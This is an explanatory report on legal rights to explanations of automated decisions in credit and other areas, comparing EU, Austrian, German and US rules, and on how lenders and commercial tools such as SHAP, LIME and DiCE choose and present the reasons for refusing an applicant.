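Borrowers in the EU now have a broader right to an explanation. Article 18(8) of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) applies whenever an assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", even if the assessment isn't solely automated and nobody has shown that the lender drew strongly on a score. It therefore covers the applicant whose file a member of staff had genuinely reviewed, who probably had no right to an explanation of the score under the GDPR.

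On request, the lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. Explaining the effects is useful because only the lender knows how it used the model's output, such as whether a score of 510 led to automatic refusal or to referral to a member of staff. The directive does not define the "risks" of the processing. They might include the chance that the model is wrong about this person, which lenders rarely mention in their letters.

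Under the directive, the explanation is one part of a right to human intervention. The applicant may also give the lender their own view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that answered every request with an automatic letter would arguably not comply, even if the letter were accurate. Applicants can use the right whether they were refused a loan or offered one on poor terms.

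When the lender refuses credit, Article 18(9) requires it to inform the applicant without delay and, where relevant, refer them to debt advice. If the assessment was based on automated processing, the lender must also say so and explain the applicant's right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. A refused borrower should now learn from the lender that software was involved, whereas under the GDPR an applicant who doesn't suspect this may never think to ask. The directive doesn't set a number of days for providing the explanation itself.

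Unlike in the SCHUFA case, the lender must explain the score even when another company calculates it. This is simpler for the applicant, who deals with one company, but the lender has to get enough information from the bureau or software supplier to give the explanation. The directive also bars lenders from using sensitive data such as health records or information from social networks, and from relying exclusively on credit history. They must document their procedures and keep the financial information they used. That should help someone who challenges a refusal months later, although Article 18 doesn't mention keeping the attributions or the version of the model.

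A successful review doesn't guarantee a loan, because the lender may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. The directive does not cover mortgages or loans above 100,000 euros, and an ordinary phone contract like CK's is probably not credit. The right also depends on national law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48* (2023) required member states to adopt the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. If a country is late, an applicant generally can't rely on the directive against a private bank. Penalties will also vary, because the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 44* (2023) lets each member state set its own, provided they are effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

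### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation beyond credit. It covers decisions that a deployer makes based on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, including systems that evaluate creditworthiness, select job applicants, decide on public benefits, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. As with the credit directive, the right applies even if a human made the final decision.

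The deployer must then give the affected person, on request, clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, the provider does not answer such requests and only has to supply the information the deployer needs, through its instructions for use. A rejected job applicant would therefore write to the employer, not the company that built the screening software. The employer has to explain the decision, not just the score, so an attribution alone would not be enough. Article 86 sets no deadline for a reply.

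The exceptions narrow Article 86 considerably. It doesn't apply to systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, or where EU or national law provides an exception. Annex III also leaves out most kinds of insurance, including car insurance, so Sarah, the imaginary driver whose insurer justified her premium by comparing her with another customer, would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A refused borrower will therefore mostly rely on the credit directive and the GDPR. Article 86 should matter most to job applicants and benefit claimants whose cases a human decided with a model's help.

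Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the regulation neither amends nor postpones it. Summaries such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* can cause confusion because they describe the delay more broadly, with the high-risk obligations for these systems moving from August 2026 to December 2027.

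However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1, which does not apply yet. The most natural reading is that the right is in force but covers no systems until December 2027. The provider's duty to supply instructions and the deployer's duty to tell people about the system are also in the postponed sections, which supports this reading. A rejected job applicant could argue that Annex III already lists recruitment software and that Article 86 refers directly to the list, but the deployer would have the stronger case.

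Many people will have to wait longer. The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union's amending regulation clarifies that what counts is the date when the first unit went on the market or into use. If a supplier sold its recruitment software to one employer in 2027, another employer could start using the same version in 2029 without taking on the new obligations. People rejected with that software would also seem to have no right to an explanation under Article 86, since it is part of the Act. It is uncertain whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design, which matters because deployers retrain many of these models regularly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a benefit claimant may have to wait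 until then.

National market surveillance authorities will enforce Article 86 in most cases, and an affected person can complain to them. The Act's list of fines doesn't include breaches of the article, so member states largely set the penalties.

### Colorado and California

Most US law on explanations concerns credit, where federal rules require lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Two states have adopted broader rules on automated decisions.

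Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a plain-language explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The GDPR's one-month period starts only when the person makes a request, so Colorado's rule should help people who don't know that a model was involved. The state's attorney general is responsible for detailed rules, which may determine whether "plain language" means a real account of the individual case or a standard paragraph about the software. The law contains exemptions, so a refused person first has to find out whether it covers the organisation. It doesn't allow private lawsuits, so unlike CK in Austria, someone who receives a useless explanation can't sue under it, but they can complain to the attorney general.

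California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use the technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care must notify people before using it and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. On request, a business must explain the purpose of the technology, how it processed the person's information to produce an output about them, and how the business used that output in its decision.

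California's rules have a similar trigger to the GDPR's: they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They are more specific about the human involvement that exempts a decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who confirms every refusal without doing this analysis would not meet that standard.

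California's rules on trade secrets favour businesses more than the EU's do. A business may leave trade secrets out of its explanation without first submitting them to a regulator or court. The underlying privacy statute also exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules will help many job applicants but far fewer bank customers. A business has 45 days to answer a request and can extend the deadline by another 45.

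### The duties compared

| Law | Trigger | What the person can obtain | Deadline | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, including a score on which another company draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied, including which personal data the organisation used | One month from the request, or three if it is complicated | Data protection authorities and courts |
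| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) and (9), since 20 November 2026 | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | An explanation of the assessment and its effect on the decision, and a human review; after a refusal, notice of the automated processing and how to contest it | Notice of refusal without delay; none stated for the explanation | National authorities |
| AI Act, Article 86, in practice from 2 December 2027 | A significant decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | Mainly national market surveillance authorities |
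| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | An adverse outcome of a decision the law covers | A plain-language explanation | 30 days from the outcome | Attorney general; no private lawsuits |
| California's rules on automated decisions, from 1 January 2027 | A significant decision in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | The purpose, how the technology processed the person's information, and how the business used the output | 45 days from the request, or 90 with an extension | California Privacy Protection Agency and attorney general |

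## How do US lenders choose the reasons in a refusal letter?

A lender in the United States must give reasons when it refuses credit, whether a scorecard, a neural network or a loan officer made the decision. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, and its detailed rules, Regulation B. The lender gives its reasons in an adverse action notice. It must also give this notice to existing customers in some cases when it worsens their terms or refuses to increase their credit.

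The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation of these rules. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either state the reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. Unlike someone relying on the GDPR, a refused US applicant doesn't need to find out whether software made the decision. But the reasons can be much briefer than the explanation the EU's Court of Justice expects.

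### What the letter must contain

The lender must state its specific principal reasons, meaning the main factors behind the refusal. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. If the invented lender from the earlier examples operated in the US, it could not write only that the applicant scored 510 and needed 560.

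The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The letter imagined earlier, which falsely cited a short time in the current job, would break this rule. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit score may list only factors in its scoring system, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This holds even when applicants may not see what the factor has to do with repaying a loan, as with the CFPB's example of the age of a car.

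However, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The invented lender could give only "percentage of credit limit used" and "length of credit history" as its reasons. An applicant who had really used 30 per cent of their limit would not learn that the lender had recorded 60 per cent.

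The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. If both software and staff take part, the reasons depend on where the application failed:

- If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score.
- If the application passed the scoring stage and an employee then refused it, they must come from what the employee reviewed.
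- If the score fell in a grey band and an employee made the decision, they must come from both.
- If the lender automatically refuses anyone with, say, a past bankruptcy, it must name that fact.

An explanation API covers only the scoring model. A lender that printed the API's top factors in every letter would give the wrong reasons whenever an employee or an automatic rule had caused the refusal.

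A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used an outside credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries). The CFPB does not accept these factors as a substitute for the principal reasons, because they explain the score and not the lender's decision. An applicant may therefore find two different lists in the same letter.

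### Deterring discrimination and informing applicants

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the duty to give reasons to Congress's 1976 amendments to ECOA and identifies two purposes behind it. One was to deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. This works only if the reasons are faithful. Otherwise a lender could refuse someone because of their race and print a harmless reason.

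The other purpose was to inform applicants, so that they could improve their finances or correct errors. Barocas and colleagues quote the legislative history, according to which applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". Stating only "length of residence" does not seem to achieve that.

Barocas and colleagues also point out that neither the law nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason. In practice, the reasons in a refusal letter depend heavily on how the lender ranks the factors.

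### The two methods in the official interpretation

The CFPB describes two acceptable methods. Both start from the points the applicant received for each factor:

1. The lender compares these points with the average for each factor among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. It names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.
2. The lender does the same, but uses the averages for all applicants.

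A lender may use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. But the two methods can give different results. In the earlier loan example, the refused applicant did worse than the average applicant on income, card use and credit history, but did worse than the applicant at the threshold only on card use. A US lender could use either comparison, so it could choose whether to mention credit history.

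The methods suit scorecards, where each factor has its own points. If the factors in a lender's model interact, the lender first has to decide how much of the score to attribute to each one.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to do this in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure, according to Shanklin and colleagues.

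Nair and colleagues demonstrated it on simulated data about 50,000 credit card customers, designed to resemble real credit records. A neural network used ten features to estimate each applicant's probability of default, and the imaginary lender refused anyone above 25 per cent. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Group related features.** The ten features became five factors: balances, credit age (the time since the applicant's first credit product), credit use, past-due accounts and recent inquiries.
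2. **Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.** Nair and colleagues based theirs on the 75th percentile of each feature, which gave a very safe applicant with an estimated default probability of 1.6 per cent.
3. **Divide the difference between the refused applicant and the reference profile.** The software uses Baseline Shapley, the Shapley calculation with a single baseline, and works in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default.
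4. **Name the factors with the largest contributions.**

The results for two refused applicants were as follows (rounded):

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 29.4% | 85.8% |
| Difference from the reference profile, in log-odds | 3.24 | 5.91 |
| Contribution of credit age | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Contribution of past-due accounts | 0 | 4.48 |
| Contribution of recent inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
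| Contribution of balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Contribution of credit use | 0.02 | −0.02 |

A letter with two reasons would give applicant A credit age and recent inquiries, and applicant B past-due accounts and credit age.

Grouping changed the reasons for applicant B. When Nair and colleagues calculated the contributions of all ten features separately, the two largest were the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue (1.85) and the total amount overdue (1.71). Credit age came third, at 1.57. Without grouping, a two-reason letter would have described the same problem twice and left out credit age.

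Grouping can hide the specific reason for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large contribution from a group of card-debt features doesn't show whether the problem was high credit use, a high balance or a low limit. The lender has to work that out another way before writing the letter. If the credit bureau had recorded the wrong limit, "card debt" would be little help to the applicant in finding the error.

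The reference profile in this demonstration seems badly suited to applicant A, who only just missed approval. The applicant's log-odds were −0.88, which is 0.22 above the 25 per cent threshold (−1.10). The procedure divided up a difference of 3.24, more than fourteen times as large, so it mostly explains why applicant A is riskier than an excellent customer. Credit age tops the list, although fewer inquiries would probably have been enough for approval.

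Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference profile close to the threshold, because applicants who want to qualify need to know where they fell short. One of the CFPB's two methods supports this, since it compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed, but the other uses the average of all applicants.

Nair and colleagues see two difficulties with comparing each applicant to the nearest profile that the lender would approve. The model only estimates what that profile is, and the lender might find it hard to explain to customers why it compared each of them with a different one. The second difficulty seems minor for applicants, since each receives only one letter.

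Nair and colleagues also want lenders to restrict the model itself. They designed their network so that, for example, more overdue accounts could never lower the estimated risk. Without this rule, a lender might have to tell someone that having too few overdue accounts counted against them. The restriction applied to six of the ten features and did not reduce accuracy on new data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of customers by risk, the restricted network scored 0.797 and an unrestricted one 0.787. The test used a single simulated dataset, so lenders might lose some accuracy on their own data.

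The idea has some support in older guidance from bank supervisors. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) write in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that the developer of a lending model must be able to show that each relationship in it is intuitive and defensible. They cite 1997 credit scoring guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

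### When two factors count only together

Even with a good reference profile, the procedure can leave out the factors an applicant would most want to know about. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds of default when they occur together, but nothing separately. Past-due accounts add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the rest of the file.

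| Factor | Baseline Shapley contribution | Reduction if only this factor were corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Past-due accounts | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, so a letter with two reasons lists past-due accounts and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

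There is still a good case for splitting joint effects. If the lender gave each factor full credit for the reduction in the last column, it would count the joint effect twice, and the four figures would add up to 13.5, although the applicant is only 9.5 above the reference profile.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also leave the main cause of a refusal out of the letter. Suppose the model adds a single penalty of 4 if an applicant has a short history, high credit use, or both, and this applicant has both. Correcting one factor changes nothing, because the other still triggers the penalty. Both factors would therefore score zero, and the letter would omit them. The Shapley calculation would give each factor 2.

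Regulation B requires the lender to disclose the actual principal reasons for a refusal, but its official interpretation does not cover how to rank factors that work together. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking needs to justify it in terms of the law's purpose of informing applicants, but they don't propose a replacement.

A lender could avoid the problem in this example by treating credit history and credit use as one group, which would rank first with a contribution of 4. But Nair and colleagues group features that tend to occur together, so the lender would have to deliberately look for pairs whose effects depend on each other. Using all four places in the letter would also work here, but it would help less with a model that has hundreds of features.

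### How well commercial tools find the reasons

Blattner and colleagues, from Stanford and the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab, tested whether the tools on the market identify the right factors. They used credit bureau records of Americans who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012 to train four models to predict serious payment problems within two years. The two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features. The two complex ones, gradient-boosted trees and a larger neural network, used 652.

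The researchers then selected 3,000 applicants for whom the gradient-boosted trees had estimated a default probability above 10 per cent, and treated them as refused. Five companies used their own tools to name four features behind each refusal. The researchers added four versions of the open-source tools SHAP and LIME.

No one knew the true reasons for each refusal, so Blattner and colleagues used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with similar values for the four named features and checked whether the model refused that person too. If it didn't, something other than those features must have affected the first decision. In the second, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and recorded how far the estimated probability of default fell.

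The average results for the complex models were:

| | SHAP, largest contributions towards default | LIME | Four random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar applicants whom the model accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in the estimated probability of default | −4 points | +1 point | 0 points |
| Refused applicants who would then qualify | 13% | 3% | 2% |

LIME did only slightly better than picking features at random, and changing the features it named made the average applicant look slightly riskier. It did much better on the logistic regression, where changing the features it named would have qualified 16 per cent of refused applicants, compared with 9 per cent for SHAP.

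The results depended heavily on how a tool used SHAP. The four successful tools listed the features that had raised the estimated risk the most. Two others ranked features by the size of their contribution in either direction, so they could list something that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. With one of these, the model accepted 24 per cent of the similar applicants. In the earlier example with a baseline of zeros, income added 120 points and card use took off 120, so a tool that ignored the signs would have put both at the top of the list. A lender could make this mistake with a single line of code, and the refusal letter would still look normal.

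Even the good tools often disagreed. For the complex models, two of the successful SHAP tools shared an average of only 1.8 of their four features for the same applicant. Blattner and colleagues conclude that most such disagreements disappear once related features and correlations are taken into account, but their figures only partly support this. When they sorted the features into 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, the overlap rose only to 2.25. It reached 3.1 when they sorted by loan product, but that scheme had only four categories, so considerable overlap was inevitable.

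### Reasons for refusal and routes to approval

Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. US law does not require lenders to identify such changes, and doing so was much harder with the complex models.

| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants who would then qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
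| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 62 | 36% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% |

For the gradient-boosted trees, the most successful tool would have qualified 98 per cent of applicants, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant. The least successful proposed four changes and would have qualified 7 per cent. The proposals were also often unrealistic. Under the logistic regression, one tool would have qualified every applicant with only four changes, but 52 per cent of those changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

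For roughly a third of applicants, the features in the proposed route to approval included none of the four reasons the same company had given for the refusal. A lender that treats its principal reasons as advice may therefore mislead people, even if the reasons are accurate.

These results probably make routes to approval look scarcer than they are. Many of the 3,000 applicants were far from the threshold, and the researchers did not account for how improving one feature often improves others. However, improving one feature can also make others worse, such as when someone pays off a card with a personal loan.

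The companies may also have improved their tools since 2023. The study anonymised its results, so a lender cannot use them to choose a product. The models had not gone through the repeated testing and revision that lenders normally carry out.

### From features to printed reasons

Blattner and colleagues could not test the last step, in which a lender turns features into the reasons applicants read, because the credit bureau required them to hide the names of some features. Lenders usually automate this step with a table that assigns each feature or group of features to a "reason code", a standard phrase such as "length of employment". The table reflects the lender's judgement about what to tell applicants.

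Many lenders take their phrases from the sample forms in Regulation B or use similarly broad ones. According to Blattner and colleagues, this lowers the risk of trouble with regulators and avoids telling competitors how the lender makes decisions. Standard phrases can also be easier to understand than feature names. But lenders have to explain a model with hundreds or thousands of features in the same four phrases as a simple scorecard, so the applicant loses more information. Three features that separately record mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late might all become "delinquent credit obligations", and someone with one wrong entry would not know which to look for.

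### The rules in 2026

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which explain how it interprets existing law. In the 2022 circular, it warned that a lender cannot excuse a failure to give accurate reasons by arguing that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand", as ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. The CFPB also reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of any approximation they use to explain a complex model, according to Blattner and colleagues.

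Under CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), a lender using AI can rely on the checklist of reasons in the sample forms only if the reasons it ticks are specific and are the principal reasons for the refusal, as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). The lender cannot tick a reason that does not accurately describe why it refused the applicant.

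The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with much of its other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues note that this did not affect ECOA or the official interpretation of Regulation B. A lender must still disclose its actual reasons, and the official interpretation makes no exception for complicated models. However, the withdrawal removed the CFPB's explicit reminder to validate explanation methods, which is unfortunate because some of the tools performed poorly in the FinRegLab tests.

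In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that removed the "effects test" from another part of Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend the harm. The CFPB concluded that ECOA does not cover such unintentional discrimination, according to KPMG's *CFPB final rules regulation b Section 1071 and disparate impact liability* (2026). Other laws, including the Fair Housing Act and state laws, remain unchanged.

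The rule kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. But it may make an accurate letter less useful to some applicants. Suppose a letter names a factor that excludes far more members of one ethnic group than of others. To have a claim under the CFPB's current reading of ECOA, the applicant would need evidence that the lender treated people differently because of their ethnicity, not just evidence of the factor's unequal effect.

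The CFPB also appears to be checking lenders less often. Hudson Cook's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026) cites a media report that the agency expected to carry out fewer than 70 examinations in 2026, all remotely. The agency averaged more than 600 "supervisory events" a year from 2020 to 2024, though that term may cover more than examinations. Examiners can ask a lender for the calculations behind its letters, which refused applicants normally cannot do. With fewer examinations, a lender that prints inaccurate reasons is less likely to be caught.

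## What explanations do people receive in practice, and do they help?

Organisations seldom publish the replies they send to people who ask about an automated decision, so most of the public evidence comes from disputes in which a regulator or court found the reply inadequate. These cases show how little explanation some people receive, but not how often this happens, because someone who gets a good explanation has no reason to complain.

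### Replies that led to fines

A customer with a high income and a good credit history applied for a credit card from Deutsche Kreditbank, a German bank. The bank's software rejected the application, and the customer asked why. According to MTR Legal's *Bank must pay fine due to GDPR violation*, the bank replied with general information about its scoring procedure and did not address the customer's case. The Berlin data protection authority fined the bank 300,000 euros in May 2023, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines.

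The general information may well have been accurate. But a customer who looks creditworthy on paper will suspect that the bank holds wrong data or that its model gives weight to something unexpected, and can't tell which from a description of the procedure. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making* quotes the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, as saying that companies must justify automated decisions in a "valid and comprehensible manner".

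Hamburg's authority imposed a larger fine in a similar case two years later. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a financial company had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit standing, then failed to inform them adequately when they asked for reasons. The fine was 492,000 euros, nearly two thirds of the total amount the authority had imposed in fines that year up to the end of September. The company accepted the fine, which would have been considerably higher if it had not cooperated and worked to improve how it answers such requests. The announcement does not name the company or quote its replies, so other lenders cannot tell from it what an adequate explanation would have looked like.

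The customers in both cities had good finances, which is probably why they pressed for reasons. An applicant with modest savings and one late payment might read the same vague reply and assume they deserved the refusal. If their file also contained somebody else's debt, they would be less likely to find out.

It is hard to tell whether fines of this kind are becoming more common. *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2025), from the German law firm Loschelder, compares the Hamburg case with a 2.7 million euro fine on a financial company and links to the Dutch authority's announcement about the credit bureau Experian. But the Dutch case was mainly about how Experian collected personal data and how little it told people about this, so it is weak evidence that fines for poor explanations are increasing.

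### The Uber and Ola drivers

Some organisations withhold an explanation because, they say, an employee made the decision, not the software. Uber took this position with drivers whose accounts it had closed over alleged fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, and ordered the company to explain the decisions. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers information about automated processes that included a fraud score, and did not accept trade secrecy as a sufficient reason to withhold it.

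The rulings matter to refused applicants because only the organisation knows how carefully an employee looked at a case. If it could avoid the duty to explain just by saying that an employee had reviewed the decision, few people could prove that the review was superficial. However, the drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group, and a person refused a credit card normally has neither. Even after the drivers won, the Amsterdam District Court held later in 2023 that Uber had still not complied with the order for two of them and owed 584,000 euros in penalties.

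### Austria after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

CK, the customer refused a ten-euro phone contract, won a ruling in 2019 that gave Dun & Bradstreet two weeks to supply meaningful information or properly justify why it could not. CK still had no explanation more than two years later, when the Vienna court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022) referred its questions to the EU Court of Justice.

The Vienna court concluded that the good rating the company had reported to CK was very probably false, because it contradicted the phone operator's refusal. If the company had instead falsely blamed the refusal on CK's address or age, nothing in the reply would have looked odd.

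Under Austrian law, the Vienna court can impose a daily penalty until a company complies. But its order has to specify exactly what the company must hand over, which is partly why it asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires. The CJEU answered in February 2025 but left those specifics to the Vienna court, and it is unclear whether CK has received an adequate explanation since.

The effect on other Austrian credit bureaus is easier to see. Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent the trade association for financial service providers a letter to pass on to credit bureaus. The authority warned that a general description of their scoring would probably no longer be enough, that the explanation must concern the individual's own case, and that breaches could lead to fines. Bureaus that still send replies like Deutsche Kreditbank's would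 find it hard to claim they didn't know the requirements.

However, Austria's highest administrative court has made explanations harder to obtain in one respect. The case, decided in June (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026), involved a mail-order company that had looked up a person's credit score in April 2019. Retailers do this to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments. Two years later, the person asked the credit bureau for information, and a lower court held that the bureau owed them an explanation because its customers rely on the score in such decisions. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling. It held that the mere possibility of a decision is not enough to require an explanation, and that the lower court should have established what the retailer decided about this person, whether the score largely determined that decision, and how the decision affected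 them.

This is a defensible reading of the GDPR, which ties the right to an explanation to an automated decision. But it leaves the person dependent on evidence held by the retailer. A web shop that doesn't offer someone payment by invoice may never tell them it has refused anything. The ruling came seven years after the retailer looked up the score, and the retailer may no longer have a record of what it did. Anyone who suspects that a score has counted against them should therefore promptly ask the shop what it decided and whose score it used, and keep the answer.

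### Legal experts assess four explanations

In the German cases, the companies' replies contained too little about the individual. A bank could instead send the output of its explanation software. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions how they would assess such output. The researchers contacted about thirty people, nine of whom completed a questionnaire. They also held six interviews of about half an hour each.

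The experts played the part of a bank's in-house legal adviser, checking explanations meant for an ordinary customer whom the bank had refused a loan. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. State and colleagues had trained it on German credit data, and it was right in about 82 per cent of test cases. The experts first read some basic information about the model and its accuracy. All of them then saw a SHAP chart of the factors that mattered across the whole model, and each saw two of three local explanations:

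- a SHAP chart for the individual customer
- a table with two counterfactuals, produced by a method called DiCE
- a pair of rules from a method called LORE, one describing why the model refused the customer and the other what would have led it to approve them

Each explanation came with a short text. Every expert judged the same methods twice, once for a customer who really was high risk and once for a customer the model had wrongly labelled high risk.

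| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Does it help the customer contest the decision? | Does it help the customer check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | Generally no | Generally no |
| SHAP, individual customer | 8 | Evenly divided | Clearly no |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | No, or unsure | Divided |

The experts mainly complained that the whole-model chart contained nothing about the customer. One also suspected that it was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the chance of a loan. The individual SHAP chart did describe the customer's case, but several experts struggled to read it, and they missed details about the single factors behind the result. Opinions on LORE ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the other explanations.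 Its rules did not show how the approval threshold would move if something else in the customer's life changed, a gap also found in other counterfactuals.

DiCE did best on contesting a decision. One expert liked that customers could use it to check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought it would please customers because they would learn how to improve their creditworthiness and could reapply, but found it no help in assessing whether the bank had discriminated against them.

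The experts also wanted reasons and motives, not just a picture of the calculation. One interviewee said that most of the explanations lacked the arguments a person would want to use. Suppose the invented applicant's card use was high because they had just paid for a funeral. They would want to argue that a single bad month is weak evidence about the future. The attribution of −60 for card use doesn't help them, because it doesn't show why the lender treats card use as a sign of risk or whether the lender considers how long the balance has been high.

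The experts' answers did not visibly differ between correct and incorrect refusals. One expert explained that the customer needs to know how the model works in either case. That is a sensible legal position, since people usually ask for an explanation because they don't know whether the decision was correct.

State and colleagues found that the experts' views on whether a method complies with the GDPR depended closely on whether customers could use its explanations to exercise their rights. Most of the experts thought customers could not do so with the explanations they saw, and State and colleagues did not conclude that any of the methods complies. One expert correctly observed that customers can contest a decision even if they don't understand the explanation, but such customers could only object to the result and hope that the reviewer finds the fault.

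The study is too small to show what lawyers in general think, and State and colleagues don't claim that it does. Only four people judged LORE. The experts also answered before the CJEU suggested, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that counterfactual information might be sufficient. Some might have viewed DiCE more favourably if they had known about that judgment. State and colleagues also had them assume that the bank was voluntarily giving honest explanations, so the results concern only the usefulness of truthful explanations.

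Much of the criticism was about presentation, which a bank could improve. One interviewee called the explanations "a very good intermediate level before the final product". The experts suggested adding plain text to the charts and combining information about the whole model with information about the individual case. One favoured a layered format, in which customers start with a short explanation and click for more, which would make it easier for explanations to be both complete and readable. But lawyers' difficulties with these methods go beyond layout. Górski cites tax law research in which lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike anything they normally worked with.

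### Compliant but unhelpful letters

A letter can meet a legal requirement, or appear to, without being much use to its reader. The official EU guidance on automated decisions, which the Datenschutzbehörde recommended to credit bureaus in its 2025 letter, gives the example of a lender that rejects a loan application because of a credit score. As State and colleagues quote the example, the lender must be able to explain the score and its rationale. The lender also explains that scoring helps it make "fair and responsible lending decisions" and that it regularly tests its methods to keep them fair, effective and unbiased.

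The invented lender could put the two reassurances in every letter unchanged. It might write: "We use a regularly tested score to help us lend responsibly. It takes into account your income, your card use and your credit history." The letter could be true, is in plain language and lists every factor in the formula, but the applicant would not learn from it that a figure in their file was wrong. After the CJEU's judgment, the letter would probably not satisfy the GDPR because it doesn't explain how the lender used the applicant's data, though a busy compliance department could easily think it complied.

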